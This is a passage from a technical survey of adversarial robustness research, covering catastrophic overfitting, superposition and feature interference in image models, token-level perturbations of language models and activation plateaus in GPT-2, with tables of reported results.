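The collapse also looked less sudden in finer measurements. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step attack directions declined from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness fell. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports another early sign, a few training images on which the attack step lowers the loss instead of raising it. Disagreement between gradients therefore seems to come before the loss of robustness, which supports Andriushchenko and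 Flammarion's account.

Pan reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness dropped. This prevented the collapse in every run of a method that also penalises differences between the class scores of clean and attacked images, but it failed with plain single-step training, where the average eventually drifts too.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare a collapsed network to one with a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular pattern in the input. In their account, single-step perturbations contain a weak pattern specific to each image's class, and the network learns to use that pattern to find the correct label. This would explain why a collapsed network can classify attacked training images at least as accurately as clean ones. When they added a training term that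 discouraged perturbations from resembling the average for their class, accuracy under a ten-step attack was 34.0% at the end of training, compared with 0.0% without the term.

The two explanations are compatible, since one concerns the path of the weights and the other concerns what the network uses to classify images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) adds that a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. The earlier finding that gradients stop agreeing still stands, but this work makes single-step accuracy and training loss even less credible as evidence of robustness. Even an attack with a few steps may miss the problem. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the ten-step attack was defeating the network.

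### Very different images with matching activations

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) ran the same kind of search as Sabour and colleagues, using standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50s. They looked for changes to a source image that would make its activations in the last hidden layer match those of a target image.

The adversarially trained networks learned from perturbations with an L2 budget of 3.0, or about two brightness steps per value on a 224×224 colour image. On ImageNet, this training reduced clean accuracy from 76.1% to 57.9% but raised accuracy under attack at that budget from 0.1% to 35.2%.

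In the standard network, the search consistently came close to the target's activations while the image still looked like the source. In the adversarially trained network, the search couldn't come close until the budget was much larger than 3.0. Engstrom and colleagues also ran the search with a budget of 1,000, which is effectively no limit because two such images can differ by at most 388. The resulting images resembled the target in their main content, even when the search started from random noise. This process is called inversion because it recovers an approximate image from its activations. It also worked for photographs from classes the network had not seen in training.

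Matching activations are therefore much better evidence that two images are similar in an adversarially trained network than in a standard one. The experiment doesn't rule out exceptions, because a gradient search can miss them. But overlooked perturbations of the kind found in collapsed networks probably don't explain the result, since Engstrom and colleagues trained with seven-step searches and found that increasing the test attack from 20 to 100 steps made little difference.

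### Beyond the training budget

The training objective places no limit on the loss outside ε, so any stability there is a side effect. Stability doesn't end abruptly at ε, however. The activations in Engstrom and colleagues' network remained hard to match well beyond 3.0. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that networks trained with small single steps kept some robustness at much larger budgets, though less than networks trained with multi-step searches at those budgets.

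An attacker with a large enough budget can still change the activations a lot, but the image usually has to change too. When Engstrom and colleagues maximised single units in the adversarially trained network, recognisable features such as stripes appeared in the image. They could also reach high activations in the standard network, but the images often stayed close to the starting image or contained patterns with no clear meaning.

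Training with a larger budget doesn't necessarily extend the stable region. Qin and colleagues compared three training methods on ImageNet at 16/255, and accuracy under attack was below 8% for all of them. At that size, the attacked images appeared to contain parts of objects from other classes, so keeping the original label may no longer be the right goal.

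## Overlapping features in image models

Slight input changes can add up to a large change in one feature of a standard network. Adversarial training makes activations more stable, but it doesn't explain this effect. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then have to overlap, so changing one feature also changes the measured strength of others.

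### How small overlaps add up

Suppose a layer's activation vector h is a sum of feature directions v_i, each of length 1 and multiplied by the feature's strength a_i. The dot product of h with the direction of feature j gives that feature's readout:

v_j·h = a_j + Σ_(i≠j) a_i (v_i·v_j).

The first term is the feature's own strength. The sum is interference from the other features, which is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other.

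*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in two dimensions. Features 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Feature 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71) in arrangement A and (0.71, −0.71) in arrangement B. The dot product of features 1 and 3 is 0.71 in both arrangements, while the dot product of features 2 and 3 is 0.71 in A and −0.71 in B. Raising feature 3 by 0.1 in arrangement B therefore raises the readout of feature 1 by 0.071 and lowers the readout of feature 2 by 0.071, although neither feature's own strength has changed.

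Now suppose each feature is evidence for one class, and an attacker wants to raise the readout of class 2 relative to class 1. Each feature's effect on this margin is its dot product with v_2 − v_1 = (−1, 1).

| Feature raised by 1 | Change in margin, A | Change in margin, B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Feature 2 | +1 | +1 |
| Feature 3 | 0 | −1.41 |

With an L2 budget of ε, the attacker increases the margin most by changing each feature in proportion to its effect on the margin. The margin then grows by 1.41ε in arrangement A and 2ε in arrangement B. In B, half of the perturbation's squared size goes into lowering feature 3, which belongs to neither class. Three features at right angles would also give 1.41ε, so overlap helps this attack only in B.

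Much weaker overlaps can still matter in high dimensions. Suppose a monitored feature overlaps with each of 1,600 others by 0.05, about the typical overlap between random directions in 400 dimensions. Few features are active on an ordinary image. If five of the others have a strength of 1, interference adds 0.25 to the readout, and a bias of −0.3 followed by a ReLU removes it. An attacker who raises all 1,600 by 0.025 makes a change of L2 size 1 and adds 2 to the readout, far more than the bias can cancel. A change of the same size to the monitored feature alone would add only 1.

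The arithmetic is the same as for a single weighted sum with many inputs, with features in place of pixels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis add that the effect can compound, because features wrongly activated at one layer become inputs to the next and interfere again. However, an attacker who can change only pixels can't set 1,600 features independently, so the example shows what overlap permits but doesn't establish what happens in a real classifier.

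### Toy models with known features

Stevinson and colleagues built small networks in which they knew the features and the correct answers. The input has one or more numbers between 0 and 1 for each class, most of them zero, and the correct class is the one whose numbers have the largest sum. The network compresses the input linearly into m dimensions and uses them to compute a score for each of the k classes. If m is smaller than k, the class directions must overlap. The researchers could recalculate the correct class after each perturbation, so they counted an attack as successful only if the prediction changed and the correct class did not.

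In such a network, the L2 perturbation that most raises the score of class t over that of class s is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_t − w_s),

where W_e is the matrix that compresses the input and w_c is the direction along which the network reads class c. This is the calculation from the three-feature example in general form. Perturbations found by projected gradient attacks had an average cosine similarity to this prediction of 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. For random directions, the average was 0.00. Adding a ReLU to the class scores of the 90-class network left the similarity at 0.92. Square Attack, a method that uses no gradients, matched the prediction less closely, with a similarity of 0.55 in that network.

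Stevinson and colleagues varied the number of classes per dimension at two layer widths to separate the effect of overlap from the effect of layer size. The table gives accuracy under attack with a perturbation budget of 0.2.

| Layer width | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
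| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Part of the fall in accuracy along each row may come from having more classes, which makes it more likely that two classes have nearly equal scores. Comparing networks with similar numbers of classes largely removes this problem. Accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions but 87.2% with ten classes in five. With one dimension per class, the networks learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget the researchers tried. When the researchers forced just one class's direction to be at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs unchanged.

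The training data also affected the arrangement. When neighbouring classes tended to be active together, networks trained from different random starts learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks on one network worked on another. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied, and only 5% of attacks transferred.

### What carried over to trained classifiers

For a more realistic test, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the gradients at the clean image to calculate how strongly each perturbation pushed each class score, then correlated these pushes with the dot products between each class's direction and w_t − w_s. They left out the original and target classes because including them would have inflated the correlation.

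| Width of narrow layer | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation, budget 2/255 | Correlation, budget 8/255 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The arrangement of the class directions predicted which other classes an attack would push up or down, especially when the layer was narrow. One attack that changed the model's prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". Geometry explains part of the stronger correlation in narrow layers. A random shift with a positive component towards the target has an average cosine similarity to the target direction of 0.64 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. The correlation would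 therefore tend to fall as the layer widens even if interference between the other classes had no effect on the attacks.

Low clean accuracy does not explain the pattern. In ResNet-50s with the same narrow layers, the correlation still fell from 0.80 to 0.33 as the layer widened, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%. The correlation can also be high without a narrow layer. In vision transformers without one, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in activations from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

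Removing the overlap in the toy models stopped attacks from succeeding, but reducing the average overlap in the vision transformers from 0.61 to 0.12 barely changed their accuracy under attack. The attack succeeded on about 80% of the images that the narrowest network had classified correctly and 85% of those that the widest had. Interference between classes can thus affect a perturbation's side effects without being the main reason it succeeds. Features in earlier layers may still overlap, or the attack may exploit something else. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but don't claim that it is necessary.

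The predictable arrangement may also depend on the network's mistakes. Runs that started from a vision transformer already trained on 14 million images reached close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In those runs, the class directions were about evenly spaced, and their order varied randomly from run to run.

### Counting active features under attack

Hidden layers have no labelled class directions, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for features in a ResNet-18. They found that, with the same number of active features, SAEs reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately than those of a standard network. They interpret this as less superposition, as in their toy models, where adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension. But the activations of a network that uses fewer features on each image would also be easier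 to reconstruct, even if its feature directions overlapped just as much.

Next, they counted the SAE features that were active on clean and attacked images. The table gives the average count as a multiple of the clean count. The figures in brackets give the increase as a number of standard deviations (σ) of the clean count. These standard deviations are calculated from the published standard errors for 100,000 images, assuming the images are independent.

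| Layer | Clean count | Single-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36 | 1.28 (1.3σ) | 1.12 (0.5σ) |
| Stage 1 | 33 | 1.29 (1.5σ) | 1.28 (1.5σ) |
| Stage 2 | 62 | 1.10 (0.7σ) | 1.23 (1.7σ) |
| Stage 3 | 73 | 1.03 (0.2σ) | 1.39 (2.7σ) |
| Stage 4 | 126 | 1.02 (0.1σ) | 2.79 (10.5σ) |

At stage 4, the multi-step attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, more than ten standard deviations above the clean average. Ordinary images rarely activate so many features together, so a count this high is a sign that the activations are unnatural, even if every individual feature stays within its normal range.

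A normal count of active features is weak evidence that activations are natural, because an attack can replace one set of features with another of the same size. The single-step attack left the stage 4 count almost unchanged, but it may still have changed which features were active. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features, so its count can't show whether an attack changed the number of active features. Gorton and Lewis also trained SAEs without this limit.

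Gorton and Lewis see the rise as evidence that attacks exploit interference, but SAE error could also cause it. Because an SAE is trained on ordinary activations, an attack may add a component that its dictionary lacks, and the SAE may then approximate that component with many weak features. For example, if the new component has a size of 10 and an overlap of 0.05 with each of 300 feature detectors in the SAE, it raises each detector's input by 0.5. That could push all 300 over their activation thresholds even if the network itself has not activated 300 meaningful features. The count would still indicate an unusual activation, but it would be weak evidence of how the attack works.

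Stevinson and colleagues ran a check on a different network, a 12-layer CLIP vision transformer, which suggests that the worst kind of SAE error is less likely there. They replaced the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and ran the rest of the network. The images had all been classified correctly before the attack, which used a budget of 0.02, or about five brightness steps.

| Layer with SAE | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
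|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |
| 8 | 99% | 1% |
| 11 | 86% | 11% |

The reconstructions preserved most of what made the attack succeed, though less of it at layer 11. A reconstruction can preserve an attack's effect and still split it among the wrong features, so this check can't confirm the number of features. Comparing SAE error on clean, noisy and attacked images would help distinguish between the two explanations for the ResNet-18 counts. Gorton and Lewis also don't report the perturbation budget for the attacks behind those counts, so the ratios can't serve as points on a sensitivity curve.

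### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Researchers originally used superposition to explain polysemantic neurons, which seem to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that this explanation was wrong for InceptionV1, an image classifier that provided some of the best-known examples. One of its neurons responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of V-shaped contours, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. It also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

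Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost all neurons in the last layer of the retrained network were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars rather than particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated concepts. These results partly conflict with an earlier paper, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which found that SAEs could split some of InceptionV1's mixed neurons into cleaner features.

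The rest of the new evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one model have a single main role, counting positive and negative activations separately. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that most neurons in another model had one role or one that clearly dominated, although some were genuinely polysemantic. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

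Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nanda is also concerned that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture of what a neuron does. This matters for adversarial inputs because an attacker can look for the responses that a survey of ordinary inputs misses.

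Even if most neurons each respond to only one thing, the directions they read can overlap. Chan (2024), in *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, distinguishes superposition from a single neuron responding to several things. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects little superposition among a transformer's neurons but some in the residual stream, the running vector that its layers read from and add to.

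A two-neuron example shows how overlapping features can reduce the perturbation an attacker needs. Suppose a car neuron has input weights (1, 0), a truck neuron has (0.6, 0.8), and each subtracts 0.7 before its ReLU. A car produces the input vector (1, 0), which activates the car neuron at 0.3. The truck neuron's weighted sum is only 0.6, so it stays off. A truck produces (0.6, 0.8) and activates only the truck neuron. On ordinary images, then, each neuron responds only to its own object. But on a picture of a car, an attacker can bring the truck neuron to its threshold by moving the input vector 0.1 along that neuron's weights. If the two neurons' weights were at right angles, the attacker would have to move it 0.7.

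The findings about neurons therefore don't rule out interference in image models. Some overlap is unavoidable at the output of a standard ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 activations. But Cammarata's work does challenge the assumption that the hidden layers of image classifiers pack unrelated features together as the toy models do. If attacks mainly exploit such packing, the retrained InceptionV1 should have flatter sensitivity curves than the original under the same attack, with curves measured in σ. If they mainly exploit overlap between related features, or the large number of inputs to each unit, the retrained model's cleaner neurons may be just as easy to perturb.

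## Changed words and tokens in language models

In the experiments on images, an attacker could change every pixel by a tiny amount. A language model, by contrast, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and looks up an embedding for each one, a vector that serves as the network's input at that position. Someone editing the text can replace, add or remove tokens, but can't make arbitrarily small changes to their embeddings.

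### Budgets that count edits

The limit on a text perturbation is usually a number or share of changed tokens. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. The closest equivalent for images is a limit on how many pixels may change, with no limit on how much each one changes.

Replacing even one token changes the embedding at its position by a large amount. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) compared token embeddings within dozens of language models. In Llama 3 8B, most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.06, so they were almost at right angles. Replacing a token with an unrelated one of the same embedding length therefore moves the vector by about √2 (1.4) times its length. Embeddings are more similar in Gemma 2 9B, where the corresponding figure is 0.40, but a replacement at that similarity still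 moves the vector by 1.1 times its length.

Related tokens such as "cat" and "cats" are closer together than unrelated ones, but there is still a gap between them. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) calculated guarantees for a small language model, BERT-tiny, that hold if no embedding value changes by more than 0.001 or 0.002. These limits are 3% to 7% of the change made by swapping a token for its nearest neighbor, so the guarantees don't cover even the smallest change of wording.

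Researchers can still perturb the embeddings within a continuous budget. For example, *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B on worst-case embedding changes of limited L2 size. But *The structure of the token space for large language models* (Robinson, Dey and Sweet, 2024) found in three models that most of the embedding space is not near any token. A perturbation within a continuous budget will therefore usually produce an input that doesn't correspond to any text.

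Counting edits has a different weakness, because the same number of edits can have very different effects. In *PerturbScore*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2023) edited film reviews and news items, then looked for the smallest L2 change to the original embeddings that affected a classifier's output as much as the edits did. The rank correlation between this L2 size and the number of edits was only 0.58 to 0.68. In one example, they replaced five words of a news item about a battery recall in two ways, and only one version changed the classifier's label, from science and technology to business.

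### The mildest swaps in BERT

In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025) measured how small token swaps affect each layer of a 12-layer BERT model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each swap replaced a token with the one whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to its own. In each of 500 reviews, they picked the five tokens whose embeddings changed least under this swap, then measured the L2 distance between the original and edited review at every layer.

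The mean distance grew with depth, except at the last layer, where it fell. Conti and colleagues attribute the fall to training, which adapts the last layer to choosing between two labels. The results also varied more from swap to swap in deeper layers. The mildest swaps mostly affected punctuation marks and numbers, which rarely matter to whether a review is positive.

Part of the growth may occur because the change spreads across the text. A swap alters the embedding at only one position, but self-attention passes information about it to the others. If 200 positions each move by 0.1, the L2 distance for the whole review is about 1.4. The distances are also not measured relative to the clean activations or their operating range σ. BERT rescales its activations in every layer, which limits differences in scale between layers, but it learns separate scale factors for each layer, so some differences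 can remain.

Conti and colleagues also found that replacing a rare word with its nearest neighbour moved the embedding more than doing the same with a common word. Changing one token can therefore move the embedding by quite different amounts, even if the attacker always chooses the most similar replacement.

### Corrupting 5% to 50% of a text

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested heavier changes to the input in *How Perturbations Propagate*. They edited 300 passages from Wikipedia articles in six ways, at rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. They made their main layer-by-layer measurements on the smallest GPT-2, a language model with 12 layers. The table shows how much each edit changed the model's generated text, measured as an edit distance scaled from 0 (identical) to 1.

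| Edit | Keeps the number of tokens | 5% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | No | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Keyboard typos | No | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Random words | No | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Synonyms | No | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Random tokens | Yes | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Tokens shuffled within a window | Yes | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

The same rate affects more words in the random-character row than in the random-word row. Changing 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, and changing 30% damages about 83%. This may explain much of the difference between the two rows at the lowest rate.

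#### Similarity of representations

To compare the activations at each layer, Chan and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let A be the matrix of clean activations, with one row per token, and B the matrix for the edited text. After subtracting each column's mean,

CKA = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ · ‖BᵀB‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is equivalent to listing the dot products between all pairs of tokens, once for the clean text and once for the edited one, and taking the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA is 1 if the tokens keep the same relations to each other and 0 if the two sets of relations have nothing in common.

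CKA can miss changes that matter to someone monitoring a feature. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) points out that CKA ignores any rotation or uniform rescaling of the activations. CKA also subtracts the means, which removes any shift that is the same for every token. An edit could therefore raise a monitored feature by 5σ at every position and leave CKA at exactly 1.

CKA also responds weakly to small changes. Usama and Chang prove that the first-order terms cancel, so CKA's drop below 1 grows with the square of a small change in the activations. If a slight shift in the activations lowers CKA from 1 to 0.99, doubling the shift lowers it to about 0.96. A graph of CKA against the edit rate therefore can't be used as a sensitivity curve.

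In GPT-2, CKA generally fell as the edit rate rose. Random characters and typos gave the lowest values, while CKA stayed comparatively high under shuffling. Before computing CKA, Chan and colleagues removed the five dimensions that varied most in the clean text, because a few extreme dimensions can dominate the measure.

#### Estimated local dimension

Activation vectors may occupy far fewer dimensions than they have entries, much as points on a sheet of paper lie on a surface with two dimensions. Chan and colleagues estimated this local dimension from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each token's activation and its two nearest neighbours in the same layer:

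d = N / Σ ln(r₂/r₁),

where the sum runs over all N activations. In a space with many dimensions, the number of points rises steeply with distance, so the second neighbour is usually only slightly farther away than the first. If it is always 10% farther away, the estimate is about 10, and if it is 5% farther away, the estimate is about 20.

Random tokens raised the estimated dimension of GPT-2's activations the most, while synonyms changed it relatively little. At the higher rates, random characters and typos lowered the dimension in the early layers, possibly because damaged words break up into short fragments that recur often and have similar activations.

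These shifts suggest that the activations of heavily edited text are arranged differently from those of ordinary text. But an unchanged dimension would be weak evidence that activations are natural, because a set of activations can move to an unusual region and keep the same dimension.

#### When positions no longer match

CKA compares tokens at the same position in the original and changed texts. If a typo splits one token into three, every later token moves two places along, and CKA compares it with the wrong token. CKA would then fall even if the model processed all the later words exactly as before. Chan and colleagues cut all texts to 128 tokens, which makes the matrices equal in size but doesn't realign the tokens.

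The paper warns that random characters, typos, random words and synonyms can change the number of tokens. The low CKA for characters and typos therefore isn't clear evidence that these edits disturb the activations most. Random tokens allow the cleanest comparison. Shuffling keeps the number of tokens but moves them to different positions within the shuffled window.

Splitting a word differently can also change the activations. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) measured the distance between a language model's hidden activations for standard and unusual splits of the 1,000 most common English words. Training on varied splits made these distances smaller, especially in deeper layers. So an experiment on typos combines the effects of the wrong letters, the new split and the mismatched positions.

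### Chosen replacements at the same positions

Random edits show the typical damage at a given budget rather than the worst possible, so Chan and colleagues also replaced tokens with ones selected to raise GPT-2's prediction error. They compared these with random tokens at the same positions. At a replacement rate of 30%, the selected tokens lowered CKA and raised the estimated dimension more than the random ones did, so the effect depends on the choice of replacement as well as the number and position of the edits.

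With 5% of tokens changed, the average prediction error (the negative log-likelihood per token) rose by 1.46 for selected tokens and 0.89 for random ones. With 30% changed, it rose by 7.1 and 4.6, respectively. The selected tokens had about 1.6 times the effect of random ones, whereas for image inputs, aligned changes can have hundreds of times the effect. The two ratios measure different things, but a smaller advantage is plausible for text because even a random token changes the embedding by a large amount.

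### SAE features after one chosen swap

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how far one chosen token could change the features that an SAE finds in a language model. They either replaced a token or added one at the end. Most texts had 5 to 30 tokens, so one token was roughly 3% to 20% of the text. They tested Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B on four collections of texts.

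The researchers added the words "The previous sentence is about" to each text and read the SAE features at the last position. Then they calculated the share of the most active features that two texts had in common. If each text has 100 such features and 25 appear in both lists, the overlap is 25%. This measure tracks which features are active, unlike the counts of active features in attacked images.

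In untargeted tests, the aim was to make the features differ as much as possible from those of the original text. One token reduced the overlap between the most active features from 100% to roughly 20–30%. Li and colleagues had selected pairs of unrelated texts with an overlap below 30%, or 35% for Gemma2-2B, so a single token could change these features about as much as switching to an unrelated text.

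In targeted tests, the goal was to make a text's features match those of a particular unrelated text. One token could nearly double the overlap between them. For example, changing "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August" raised the overlap with a sports headline from 27% to 61%. The overall results are averages over every position in the text, so an attacker who picks the best position could do better.

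Some of this instability appears without an attack. When Li and colleagues replaced one word with a synonym, the overlap with the original features fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE. These swaps never switched the selected individual features on or off. Tokens chosen by an attack could switch over 60% of the selected features, and about 90% when the aim was to turn them off. The attacks consistently failed to turn on the features with the lowest activations on the original text, many of which may never activate on any input.

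#### Movement in the features and in the model

Li and colleagues conclude that the swaps changed the model's activations little. They base this on linear probes, simple classifiers that each predict one property of a text from the activations, such as whether a news headline is about business. After the swaps, the share of texts in which a probe failed to detect the property rose by at most 4.5 percentage points.

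However, a probe measures only one direction, and the activations could have moved a long way in others. The SAE features are a fixed function of the activations, so the activations must have moved at least a little. But even a small movement can change the overlap if many features lie near their thresholds. For example, a feature with a threshold of 1.00 and an input of 1.01 switches off if the input drops by 1%. Li and colleagues didn't report the change in σ, which would help show whether the swaps moved the activations a lot or the SAE amplified a small movement.

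Another possible reason is that many features depend heavily on particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that a few tokens accounted for most of the activation of 30% to 78% of top-ranked features, depending on the model, layer and texts.

#### Opposite trends with depth

Li and colleagues repeated the tests at several layers of Gemma2-9B and Llama3-8B. Untargeted changes became more effective in deeper layers. The highest overlap from targeted changes fell with depth, but the overlap between the two texts before the swap also fell. The drop under targeted changes is therefore not evidence that deeper features are more stable.

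A change that grows from layer to layer would make it easier to disrupt the original features, but not to steer the activations towards particular new ones. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and add that deeper layers represent more abstract and distributed information. The growth that Conti and colleagues measured in BERT is consistent with the untargeted result.

### Comparing text and image budgets

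Dividing the L2 norm of the change by the L2 norm of the input gives a rough common scale for token replacements and image perturbations. If all embeddings have equal length and are orthogonal to each other, replacing a share p of the tokens changes the input by √(2p) times its length. That is 32% when p is 5% and 45% when p is 10%. An L∞ budget of 8/255 changes a uniformly mid-grey image by at most 6%. By this measure, even the lowest rate of random token replacement is a larger change than a typical image attack. These percentages depend on where zero is set for embeddings and pixel values, so the comparison gives only an order of magnitude.

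The changes also differ in how visible they are. One of Li and colleagues' swaps turned "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views" into "Office UITableView Sees Profit Below Views", which a reader would notice at once. Limiting an attack to one token doesn't ensure that the change is hard to see or that it preserves the meaning.

Doubling ε for an image lets a perturbation go twice as far in the same direction, whereas doubling the number of swaps lets an attacker change twice as many positions, which typically increases the L2 size by a factor of only 1.4. Swaps also can't be made arbitrarily small, so no swap budget guarantees that linearisation is accurate.

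Researchers could still plot a sensitivity curve for text, showing the largest change in a feature for one swap, two swaps and so on. But Conti and colleagues chose the mildest swaps, Chan and colleagues mostly averaged over random edits, and Li and colleagues searched for large changes only with one token changed. None of them measured features in σ, so their results can't show whether language models are more or less sensitive than image classifiers. The trends can still be compared. In both kinds of network, changes often grow with depth, and chosen changes have more effect than random ones. Researchers can measure a continuous response in a language model by perturbing its activations directly.

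## Flat and steep regions in language model activations

Researchers usually perturb a language model's activations directly by recording the residual stream (the running vector that each layer adds to) at an early layer and shifting it by a known amount. They then run the remaining layers and measure how far the activations at a late layer have moved.

These experiments measure how later layers respond to a change in an early layer, but not how much text an attacker would have to edit to cause that change. Most of them also use random or preselected directions instead of searching for the worst one, so their curves are lower bounds on the worst-case sensitivity.

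### Plateaus around ordinary activations

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) ran ten-token passages of web text through the smallest GPT-2. They changed the residual stream after the first of the 12 layers, at the last token only. They measured the effect on the output with the KL divergence, which is zero if two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge.

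In one experiment, each activation was rotated in a random direction while its length was kept constant. The output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°, which moves the vector by 68% of its length. This flat region around a real activation is called an activation plateau. When the experiment started instead from artificial activations, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the output began to change immediately.

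The KL divergence exaggerates how flat a plateau is. For small changes in an activation, it grows with the square of the change, so the curve starts out flat for any smooth network. If a rotation of 1° gives a divergence of 0.0001, a rotation of 2° gives about 0.0004. This exaggeration can't explain why real and artificial activations behave differently, since Heimersheim and Mendel used the same measure for both.

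Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, measured the L2 distance at the last layer. Their curves begin with a gently sloping straight line, which they identify as the plateau, and then rise sharply. The steepest rise came at an average perturbation size of 26 when moving toward a random target and 21 when moving toward another real activation. Activations at that layer are typically about 56 long, so the edge of the plateau lies at roughly 37% to 47% of an activation's length.

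The gap between 21 and 26 suggests that the model is more sensitive to changes towards real activations. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported the same difference, but Heimersheim later added a note expressing less confidence in it because of a follow-up with Lee. *Investigating sensitive directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that the choice of random directions might account for much of the effect. Giglemiani and colleagues drew their random targets in the same way, so the same doubt applies to their figures.

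### Regions that sharpen with training and size

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually changed one prompt's activations into another's. They took the activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, replaced A with A + α(B − A), raised α from 0 to 1 in small steps, and measured the distance d(α) between the new output and the original one. Dividing by d(1) puts every pair of prompts on the same scale.

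For two prompts that differed only in their last word, "very" or "in", the curve was flat, jumped near the middle and was flat again. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two activations lie in separate stable regions, within which the output hardly changes. For two prompts about a dusty book, ending in "mist" and "dust", the curve was almost straight, which they take as a sign that both activations share a region. Similar prompts have similar outputs, so d(1) is small, and the straight line may represent a slight change spread evenly over the path rather than higher sensitivity.

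The researchers then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts on models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Models with random weights gave nearly straight curves. The jump was steeper later in training and in larger models. The flat regions therefore come from training, not from the architecture alone. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families but named Gemma as an exception.

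A path between two unrelated prompts usually crossed one boundary between stable regions, while hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates (values that scale its neurons' outputs) changed sign. Most of these sign changes have little effect on the output, so their number is evidently a poor guide to how much the output bends.

#### How the layers build a plateau

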